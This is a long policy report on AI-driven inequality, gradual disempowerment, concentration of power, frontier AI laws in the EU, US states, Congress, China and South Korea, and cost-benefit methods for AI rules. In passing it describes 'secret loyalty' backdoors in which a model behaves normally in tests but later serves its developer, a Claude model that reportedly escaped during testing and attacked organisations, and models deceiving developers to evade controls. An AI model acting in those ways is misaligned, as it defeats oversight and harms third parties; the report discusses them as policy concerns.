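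A policy can address one problem caused by inequality without addressing another. Suppose AI makes a few shareholders very rich, and the government taxes them to pay everyone else a comfortable income. Hardly anyone is poor and shops have plenty of customers, but the shareholders may still fund political parties and own the news media. Limits on political donations would help reduce that influence but would not help a translator who has lost her job.

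### From lost wages to lost influence

The argument about democracy begins with tax. Korinek and Lockwood point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that rich countries rely mainly on taxing labour income, which AI may reduce just when more people need help.

Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. If wages are 60 and capital income is 40, it collects 24, three-quarters of it from workers. Now suppose AI raises output from 100 to 130 but cuts the share paid as wages from 60% to 20%. The government then collects only 23.4, a third of it from workers, although the economy is 30% larger. It could make up the shortfall by taxing capital more, and *The future of tax policy* (2026) predicts that the main tax burden will have to shift away from labour. But the government would then depend on the owners of AI for revenue, much as it once depended on workers.

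Workers would also lose bargaining power, because a strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with software. Owners would have more to spend on lobbying and election campaigns. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) expect inequality to weaken democracy through both elite influence and public discontent. The original essay, *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), describes a feedback loop in which a weakened democracy adopts policies that increase inequality further.

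### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this loop to the whole of society. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden AI takeover, in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because governments and firms need their work. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers.
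3. As AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. Firms and countries that insist on keeping people in charge lose ground to faster and cheaper rivals.
4. AI systems also pursue existing rewards more effectively, including rewards for things that are bad for people.
5. The loss of influence spreads from one area to another. A company that earns more by automating can spend more on lobbying and advertising for policies that let it automate further.
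6. Eventually people can no longer command enough resources or political power to change course.

This could happen even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does exactly what its owner asks. In the milder version, people grow richer but have less and less say. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

Redistribution would not necessarily help. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if citizens live on payments from the state and no longer fund it through taxes, they lose economic leverage over the state while it gains leverage over them. They compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenues and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Saudi Arabia's population, for example, is fairly comfortable but has little say in how it is governed. But Norway was already a stable democracy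 when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may survive if they exist before the money arrives.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing would probably organise, protest and elect different governments, and the resulting conflict could slow or reverse AI's spread. There are already signs of discontent. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 US presidential election, though he concedes that it is not yet on Gallup's list of voters' main concerns.

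Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to sway the voters and politicians who might stop them. This is possible, but they do not show that it would usually work. AI companies have rivals and enemies with money of their own, and the experiments on persuasion give no reason to think that one side could keep a whole electorate quiet for decades.

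The claim that the loss would be permanent needs the most support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, so disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and never again have a realistic way to regain it. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a vote matters only if officials can and will carry out what voters want.

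It is also unclear why every human would lose. The owners of the companies that run the AI systems have good reason to keep the profits and the power to give orders. Unless they too lose control of their systems, it is more likely that a small number of people would hold most of the power. That outcome would still be bad, and predicting it requires fewer assumptions.

### Which links have evidence?

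AI has not yet clearly lowered the labour share. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, notes that the American share stayed largely between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, despite enormous technological change. Kulveit and colleagues cite similar stability but expect AI to end it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and freed people to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to do those as well, so we can't tell from past data which side is right.

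There is more evidence on whether inequality harms democracy, but it conflicts. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 23 periods between 1995 and 2020 in which elected leaders undermined courts, legislatures, the press or elections. They measured inequality mainly with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same income to 100 if one person has it all. In their simplest model, each extra point raises the odds of democratic erosion by about 7%. The predicted probability of erosion in a given year is 4% for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States and 31% for South Africa.

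The chance that erosion will begin in a given year is much lower than these figures, because the average period of erosion lasted nine years. The link held up in more than 100 versions of the analysis. But unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, and 23 cases are too few to separate many possible causes.

Ansell and Samuels (2018), in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, found that inequality had no effect on democracy in more than 100 countries since 1960, however they measured the two. They suggest that rich people have little reason to undermine democracy because it protects their property and they often helped to design its institutions. Their study covers a longer period than Rau and Stokes's and looks at the overall quality of democracy, which may explain part of the disagreement. Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon (2025), in *Inequality, income, and democracy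 in perspective*, call earlier results mixed and inconsistent. The critical essay *Does inequality undermine democracy?* quotes the 2025 paper's finding of "no discernible net effect" and faults Rau and Stokes for not ruling out enough other explanations.

AI would change inequality within countries, so comparing a country with itself over time is more relevant than comparing, say, Sweden with South Africa. *Enough is enough?* (Douwenga, van Ham and colleagues, 2026) finds that people support democracy less when their country's income inequality is higher. Schechtl (2025) compares the 50 US states, which share a constitution, and concludes that wealth inequality and partisan politics together erode democratic institutions. However, support for democracy can fall without democracy being lost, and US states may not be typical.

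Research on whose wishes governments follow is also mixed. Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and concluded that policy reflects the preferences of the rich better, though results varied widely between studies. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* reports that some studies find no such advantage, and that one finds redistribution follows middle-class wishes most closely.

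All of this research is about societies that still needed most of their workers. It helps show whether money buys influence today, but it cannot test what would happen to a democracy whose citizens had little economic value.

### When a few people control the best models

*Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could remove checks on leaders by doing the work of people whose cooperation they now need. A general who wants to stage a coup needs soldiers, who may refuse, and a company chief who breaks the law needs employees, who may resign or talk to a journalist. Amazon needs about 1.5 million people to run it, but a comparable future company might need very few.

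The analysis describes three routes to extreme power, which could reinforce one another. Someone could seize an institution, for example by controlling military AI that obeys one official instead of the law. A company could grow so rich that governments depend on it. The owners of popular AI advisers could distort what everyone else knows. The most technical version is a "secret loyalty", in which a developer trains a model to behave normally in tests but serve the developer's interests after governments and firms have adopted it.

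Evidence suggests that the market is concentrated, but not that anyone has gained this kind of power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, the connections that let a firm's software call a model. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that such a lead can last because computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance more computing power. But customers can switch between the three companies, which compete fiercely, and open-weight models are only months behind. Power would become much more concentrated if one developer gained a long lead and kept its best model to itself.

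Rules on AI could help here in a way they cannot with wages. Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and the law could require companies to disclose how they use unreleased models and protect employees who report abuses. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds publicly owned AI infrastructure to these measures and treats competition as a way to protect democracy as well as lower prices.

As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, government oversight that makes it harder for a company to seize power may make it easier for officials to do so. Legislators, courts and independent auditors therefore need access as well as the executive. Preventing concentration of power also conflicts with preventing misuse. If only one organisation had a model that could help build a biological weapon, fewer people could misuse it, but that organisation would have enormous power.

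### One instrument for each goal

The case against using AI rules to address income inequality is strong. Inequality builds up slowly and has many causes, including trade, housing, education, inheritance and weak trade unions. A tax on high incomes reduces inequality whatever made people rich, while a rule on AI models does nothing about the other causes. This holds even though the experts in the MIT-led survey rated inequality among the hardest risks to reduce.

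The economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government with several independent goals generally needs at least as many independent instruments. Suppose its only instrument is a delay before companies may release new models. Three months might be enough to test for dangerous biological abilities, but protecting call-centre workers' pay might require a delay of ten years. No single delay suits both goals. If the government can also provide income support, it can set the delay at three months and help the workers directly.

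Under this principle, regulators still have to consider side effects. A safety rule can increase concentration if it costs every company the same amount. A $20 million testing duty takes 0.2% of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion, but half the revenue of one with sales of $40 million. Exempting small developers of less capable models would avoid most of that harm. The effect is probably modest at the frontier, because such a duty would add little to the cost of training a leading model.

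### Could taxes come too late?

Relying on taxes assumes that governments can collect them, but an AI company can serve customers in one country from computers in another and record its profits in a third. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries acting alone may fall behind, and that the most powerful economies could then be those where people have the least influence. National limits on AI models face the same difficulty, so they are not a good substitute for taxes. Because profits move so easily, countries have reason to cooperate on tax, or to tax sales to customers, who move less easily.

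Timing is a more serious problem. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments must tax AI before they come to depend on it, because once they do, they will have little incentive to look after citizens. Voters may not correct inequality on their own either, since Sharif and Schwarz (2026) re-examined earlier research and found no statistically significant effect of democracy on income inequality.

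However, taxing too early also has drawbacks. ITIF objects that higher taxes on capital discourage investment and that the collapse in wages that would justify them may never come. A government could instead pass the tax now but have it take effect only if the labour share falls well below its historical range, say to 50%. Companies would have little to fear from the tax if ITIF is right. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the law would already be in place when workers began to lose influence, although a later government could still repeal it.

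## Which laws already rest on these risks, and what do they leave out?

Frontier AI laws mostly address weapons and cyberattacks. EU law also addresses political manipulation, which American frontier laws barely address. No major AI law is designed to limit income inequality. The EU has the broadest rules and the largest fines, but in early December 2026 it was still preparing its first formal investigations of frontier companies.

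### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with systemic risk as the Act defines it. It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25, well over it.

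A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, though it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. It explains in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such cases, and that it can change the threshold. It may need to do so because efficient training can produce a strong model with far less computing. DeepSeek-V3 competed with leading models in late 2024 after being trained with only about 3 × 10^24 operations.

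Article 55 of the Act gives companies with such models four duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model against theft and hacking

The Code of Practice turns the second duty into a cycle. A company identifies the risks its model could pose, analyses each one, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. If a risk is above its limit, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or does not release it. The company also sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

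The Code sets deadlines for a first report on an incident: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. By comparison, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it internally.

Companies that don't sign the Code must comply with the Act in another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

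### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. That day it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After the summer's incidents, a spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July.

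The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models have systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic about a Claude model that reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

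Formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

These cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents that happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the EU's main law on frontier AI does not cover the stage at which agents have broken into other organisations without anyone intending it.

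The same doubt applies to incident reporting. OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

The Commission also has limited means to check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

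### Elections, deepfakes and hiring in EU law

The Code covers harmful manipulation by AI models, while the Digital Services Act covers the platforms through which influence operations reach an audience. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year any foreseeable harm to elections and public debate. They must then reduce the risks they find, and can face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok over its handling of election risks, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election.

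This duty applies even if no one can show that votes changed, which suits a harm so hard to measure. But it does not cover a private conversation with a chatbot unless the chatbot is part of a designated platform or search engine.

The AI Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour if significant harm is likely. Since August 2026 it has required labels on deepfakes. Its stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems cover AI meant to influence how people vote, and AI that selects job applicants or helps decide whom to promote or dismiss. But 高 reports that amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027. From 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

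The hiring rules are the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing inequality. They may prevent software from unfairly rejecting women or older applicants, but they don't help applicants if AI has eliminated the job.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

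SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
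- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves out much of the hacking seen so far. For example, the attack on Mexican government agencies would probably not count even if it had done far more damage, because a person directed the AI throughout.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would not qualify on that ground. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

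New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the law close to California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a stricter deadline than California's, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counts three state laws on frontier developers, the third of which is in Illinois.

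### Three proposals in Congress

No comparable federal law exists, but Congress has three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
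- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent checkers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

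The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months.

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, shows how much a law's scope depends on its definitions. It used California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts cyber in the same clause as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a model that helped a human hacker could count. The July version also treated loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one was injured, according to the office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

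The July bill counted spending as well as revenue when defining a "large" developer. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, a developer needed $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to qualify. A start-up that had spent $3 billion and earned $60 million a year would have qualified, but California would treat it as a smaller developer with fewer duties.

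None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, though the July bill would have overridden some. This is a large change from the federal government's opposition to state regulation of frontier AI, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes.

The White House currently asks more of companies than federal law requires. Roll Call reports that an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models around the start of June. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. Without a law, a later president could drop it.

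### China, South Korea and the wider picture

China regulates AI mainly through rules on content and on services offered to the public. Its 2023 Interim Measures ban generated content that threatens state power or social stability, and require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material. These rules restrict political manipulation, but they protect the government's control of information more than voters' freedom to choose. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, and its first version mentioned a widening regional gap in access to AI. But the framework is guidance without legal force.

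South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's law. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A separate election law covers political manipulation. Since 2024, it has banned deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote.

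In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, Qiao and colleagues examined public information up to 31 August 2026 on 22 indicators, such as laws, testing and incident reporting. Most countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical testing, checking compliance and holding companies to account. This is not surprising, because announcing an institute is easier than learning to test a frontier model. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The researchers counted only what governments publish, so they could have missed confidential work, such as classified tests.

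### When company promises become law

Many of these laws build on frameworks that companies wrote for themselves. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards the company will add if a model reaches it. Anthropic's framework, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish such frameworks, but there was no legal penalty for breaking the promise.

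SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and California's attorney general can seek a fine if they violate it or make false statements about it. But each company decides what to promise, and it may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises little therefore runs less risk of a fine than one that promises a lot.

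Companies' safety frameworks also differ. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, written in 2025, explains that Meta required safeguards only if a model had every ability needed for a given threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had only some. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. California's law allows either choice, but anyone who signs the EU Code's safety chapter must analyse manipulation even if their own framework leaves it out.

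Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that the government should set safety standards and require independent audits. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, OpenAI takes a more favourable view of voluntary arrangements, treating companies' existing commitments and government testing before release as building blocks for federal rules.

### Coverage by domain

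The table omits the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act because their coverage would depend heavily on how a future regulator used its powers.

| Law or bill | Cyberattack | Weapons and other crime | Political manipulation | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Covered | Weapons and fake sexual images covered; fraud mostly left to other laws | Covered; some rules delayed to 2027 | Only unfair treatment, for example in hiring |
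| EU Digital Services Act | Not a focus | Illegal content on large platforms | Covered on large platforms | Not covered |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic attacks without meaningful human oversight | Weapons; other crimes only if catastrophic and without such oversight | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Catastrophic attacks | Catastrophic weapons risks | Not covered | Not covered |
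| China's binding AI rules | Mostly left to other laws | Illegal content | Political content controlled by the state | Only discrimination |
| South Korea's AI and election laws | General duty to reduce risk | General duty to reduce risk | Deepfakes before elections | Only unfair treatment, for example in hiring |

Existing laws cover weapons and cyberattack most, manipulation partly and inequality hardly at all. Within misuse, laws on frontier models cover weapons, while everyday fraud and sexual images fall mostly under other laws. In the United States, for example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

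### Why inequality and elections get less attention

One reason is how these laws define harm. A million frauds of $2,000 each cost $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but they are not a single incident. A manipulated election may kill nobody and destroy no property. In June, a federal draft called the Great American AI Act offered a wider definition by leaving out the words "single incident", as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The July version of the FRONTIER Act put them back.

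The EU has a different constraint because it passed the AI Act mainly under its power to regulate the single market. Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty excludes taxes and employees' rights from that power, and EU tax laws generally need the agreement of all 27 governments. The Commission could not have used the Act to redistribute the gains from AI, even if it had wanted to.

The kind of evidence available also matters. A company can test whether a model hacks a practice network before releasing it, but no test of a model can show what it will do to wages in five years. Dramatic results can also move politicians. Trahan wrote that news of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support the June draft, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Yet lawmakers have acted on weapons and hacking without complete evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic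 Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint rely on methods that do not yet exist. Lawmakers therefore probably give expected severity as much weight as good measurement.

Rules on political speech face special legal obstacles in the United States. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms and the other on free-speech grounds. By June 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, while a bill against deceptive AI in federal elections had only been introduced, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Politicians also have a stake in the election bill, because their own campaigns use AI-generated ads.

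Inequality has had few advocates in the debate over frontier AI rules. The June draft had sections on workforce development, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes, but the July bill kept only the core frontier safety measures. The September letter to the Senate left jobs and elections out of its minimum demands, although the Economic Security Project's campaigning arm and Common Cause, a group that works on democracy, both signed it.

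Tax and labour law can fill the gap on wages, but not the gap on concentrated control of the best models. The SAFE AI Act would do more about such control than the EU Code because its evaluators would see models that a company keeps for itself, though the evaluators would report to the executive branch.

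## How can a policy against these risks be assessed?

A law can cover a risk without reducing it, so to judge whether a policy is worth having, a government has to compare what happens under it with what would have happened otherwise. It can observe only one of the two, but it can still reason carefully before adopting a rule and plan how to learn from experience afterwards. Calculation helps a lot with fraud, somewhat with cyberattacks and very little with damage to democracy.

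### Five steps

Suppose a government is considering an early-access rule. AI companies would have to give hospitals, power companies and other essential services access to any model with strong hacking skills 30 days before everyone else, so that these services could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The first step in assessing a policy is to define the harm in terms that can be measured, such as the number of attacks that shut down an essential service for more than a day. "Cyber risk" is too vague. The choice of measure also affects whose harm counts most. Fry argues that risk scores reflect dominant views about whose interests matter most and leave out marginalised groups. If the government measured harm in lost revenue, for example, an outage at a bank would count for far more than one at a rural clinic.

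Next, the government describes what would happen without the rule. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview although no law required it. If other developers would do the same without being required to, the rule changes little. Attackers will also have better tools next year whatever the government does, so attacks could increase even if the rule is working.

The third step is to trace how the rule is meant to reduce harm and put a rough number on each link. Suppose tests identify 80% of the dangerous models, half of the essential services use their early access, those services find 40% of the flaws attackers would have used, and they fix 60% of these in time. The rule then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or only about 10%, of the attacks, even though no single link looks hopeless. The estimate also helps compare improvements to the rule. Getting every service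 to use its access would double the benefit, while perfect tests would add only a quarter. The 10% figure is too high if attackers who find one flaw closed use another instead.

The fourth step is to estimate costs and side effects. Everyone else waits 30 days for a useful model, a careless hospital might give attackers early access, and the government needs staff to decide who qualifies. Some official estimates exist for the cost of paperwork. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* uses California's assessment of its rules on risk assessments and automated decisions as a lower bound for what AI regulation might cost elsewhere.

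Finally, before the rule starts, the government decides what would count as failure, because supporters can explain away almost any result afterwards. It might agree to repeal or rewrite the early-access rule if fewer than a third of hospitals use it within two years. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place this decision in the planning stage, along with the decision about how much risk is acceptable. How much risk to accept is not a purely technical question. Cold War risk analyses for nuclear systems set thresholds that engineers still use, but Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that governments have not agreed on any for AI. They want democratic deliberation about what level of harm people should accept.

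### Seven criteria

A policy can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so assessors usually apply several.

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How much less harm occurs than would occur without the policy? |
| Cost | What do companies, users and the government give up, including delayed benefits? |
| Proportionality | Would a milder measure achieve nearly as much? |
| Effects on rights | Does the policy limit speech, privacy or fair treatment more than its aim requires? |
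| Who gains and loses | Which groups become safer, and which groups pay? |
| Enforceability | Can someone outside the company detect a violation and act on it? |
| Ease of revision | How quickly can the government change or repeal the policy if it fails? |

There is no formula for combining these. Scanning every private message for signs of fraud might be effective and cheap but still unacceptable. American practice leaves room for such judgements. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), White House guidance the government has since withdrawn, quotes an older executive order under which an agency may adopt a rule only if its benefits "justify" its costs. The order also states that some benefits and costs are hard to quantify.

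### Break-even analysis

When nobody knows how large a rule's benefits will be, an agency can use break-even analysis to work out how large they would have to be to cover the costs. Sunstein (2024), a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, advises agencies to quantify what they can, acknowledge what they cannot, and use break-even analysis to decide.

For a rule against a disaster, the basic formula is:

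yearly benefit = yearly probability × loss × share of the risk removed

A probability that covers several years must first be converted to a yearly one. A 10% chance of disaster over five years means a 90% chance of avoiding it for all five. The chance of avoiding it in one year is the fifth root of 0.9, or about 0.979, so the yearly risk is about 2.1%. If this is rounded to 2%, a rule that removes 10% of the risk of a $100 billion loss has a benefit of $200 million a year. All these inputs are hypothetical, although many experts in the MIT-led survey gave probabilities of roughly this size. The table shows how the benefit changes with the inputs.

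| Case | Yearly probability | Loss | Share of risk removed | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | $100 billion | 10% | $200 million |
| Disaster less likely | 0.2% | $100 billion | 10% | $20 million |
| Smaller loss | 2% | $10 billion | 10% | $20 million |
| Rule barely works | 2% | $100 billion | 1% | $20 million |
| Rule works well | 2% | $100 billion | 50% | $1 billion |
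| Unlikely but enormous loss | 0.1% | $10 trillion | 10% | $1 billion |

People argue mostly about the probability, but the share of risk removed affects the answer just as much and can be just as uncertain.

It is often more useful to do the calculation in reverse and find how much of the risk a rule must remove to break even. A rule that costs $50 million a year has to remove 2.5% of the risk in the starting case. If the disaster is ten times less likely, the rule has to remove 25%. If it is a hundred times less likely, the expected loss is $20 million a year, and even a rule that removed the whole risk would cost more than it saved. Two people who disagree tenfold about the probability could both support a rule that they expect to remove a quarter of the risk.

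### Enormous losses and things without a price

Suppose frontier AI could cause three kinds of disaster: one costing $1 billion, with a 50% chance each year; one costing $100 billion, with a 2% chance; and one costing $10 trillion, with a 0.1% chance. The expected yearly losses are $0.5 billion, $2 billion and $10 billion. The worst disaster would happen once in a thousand years on average, but it accounts for 80% of the total. If its probability is really 0.01%, the total falls from $12.5 billion to $3.5 billion. No available data could distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, so the estimated total depends mainly on the probability of the worst disaster, which people know least about.

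In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would support about 0.5% of GDP a year.

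Smaller disasters can still add up. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects frequent "normal accidents" in complex systems that rely on AI. In 2025 he and David Frelinger described plausible incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars or more, most of them well short of a national catastrophe. A government that plans only for the $10 trillion case could miss cheap ways to reduce these losses.

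Officials can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the worst cases. In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) points out that agencies use break-even analysis when they are too uncertain to make an ordinary estimate, so their upper and lower limits may be unreliable too. Agencies failed to anticipate hijacked planes as weapons, a deep-water oil blowout and a tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns. If officials ask only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point, they overlook a small chance of harm many times that size, and they grow more confident with each year that passes without a disaster.

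Farber also describes an agency's attempt to price dignity in a cost-benefit analysis of American rules on prison rape. The analysis valued a forcible rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000, and some forms of sexual touching by staff at $600. By his calculation, the figures for rape imply that someone would accept an extra 1% yearly chance of being raped for about $4,000 more pay. He sees no reason to trust such an estimate. A price for the harm done by a sexual deepfake would have the same problem.

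Democratic legitimacy is even harder to price. The cost of rerunning Romania's annulled election, for example, would include staff and ballot papers but not what voters lose when they stop trusting the count. It is better to report such effects separately, in their own units, such as the number of people who received a wrong voting date or lost the right to say something. Elected politicians can then publicly weigh them against the effects measured in money.

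### Pricing disasters that have not happened

American insurers already estimate the cost of hypothetical disasters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares insurers' losses from a large attack. According to the US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the government would pay in 2025 only if insured losses exceeded $200 million in the year. It would then cover 80% of each insurer's losses beyond a deductible, up to a cap of $100 billion for the government and insurers together.

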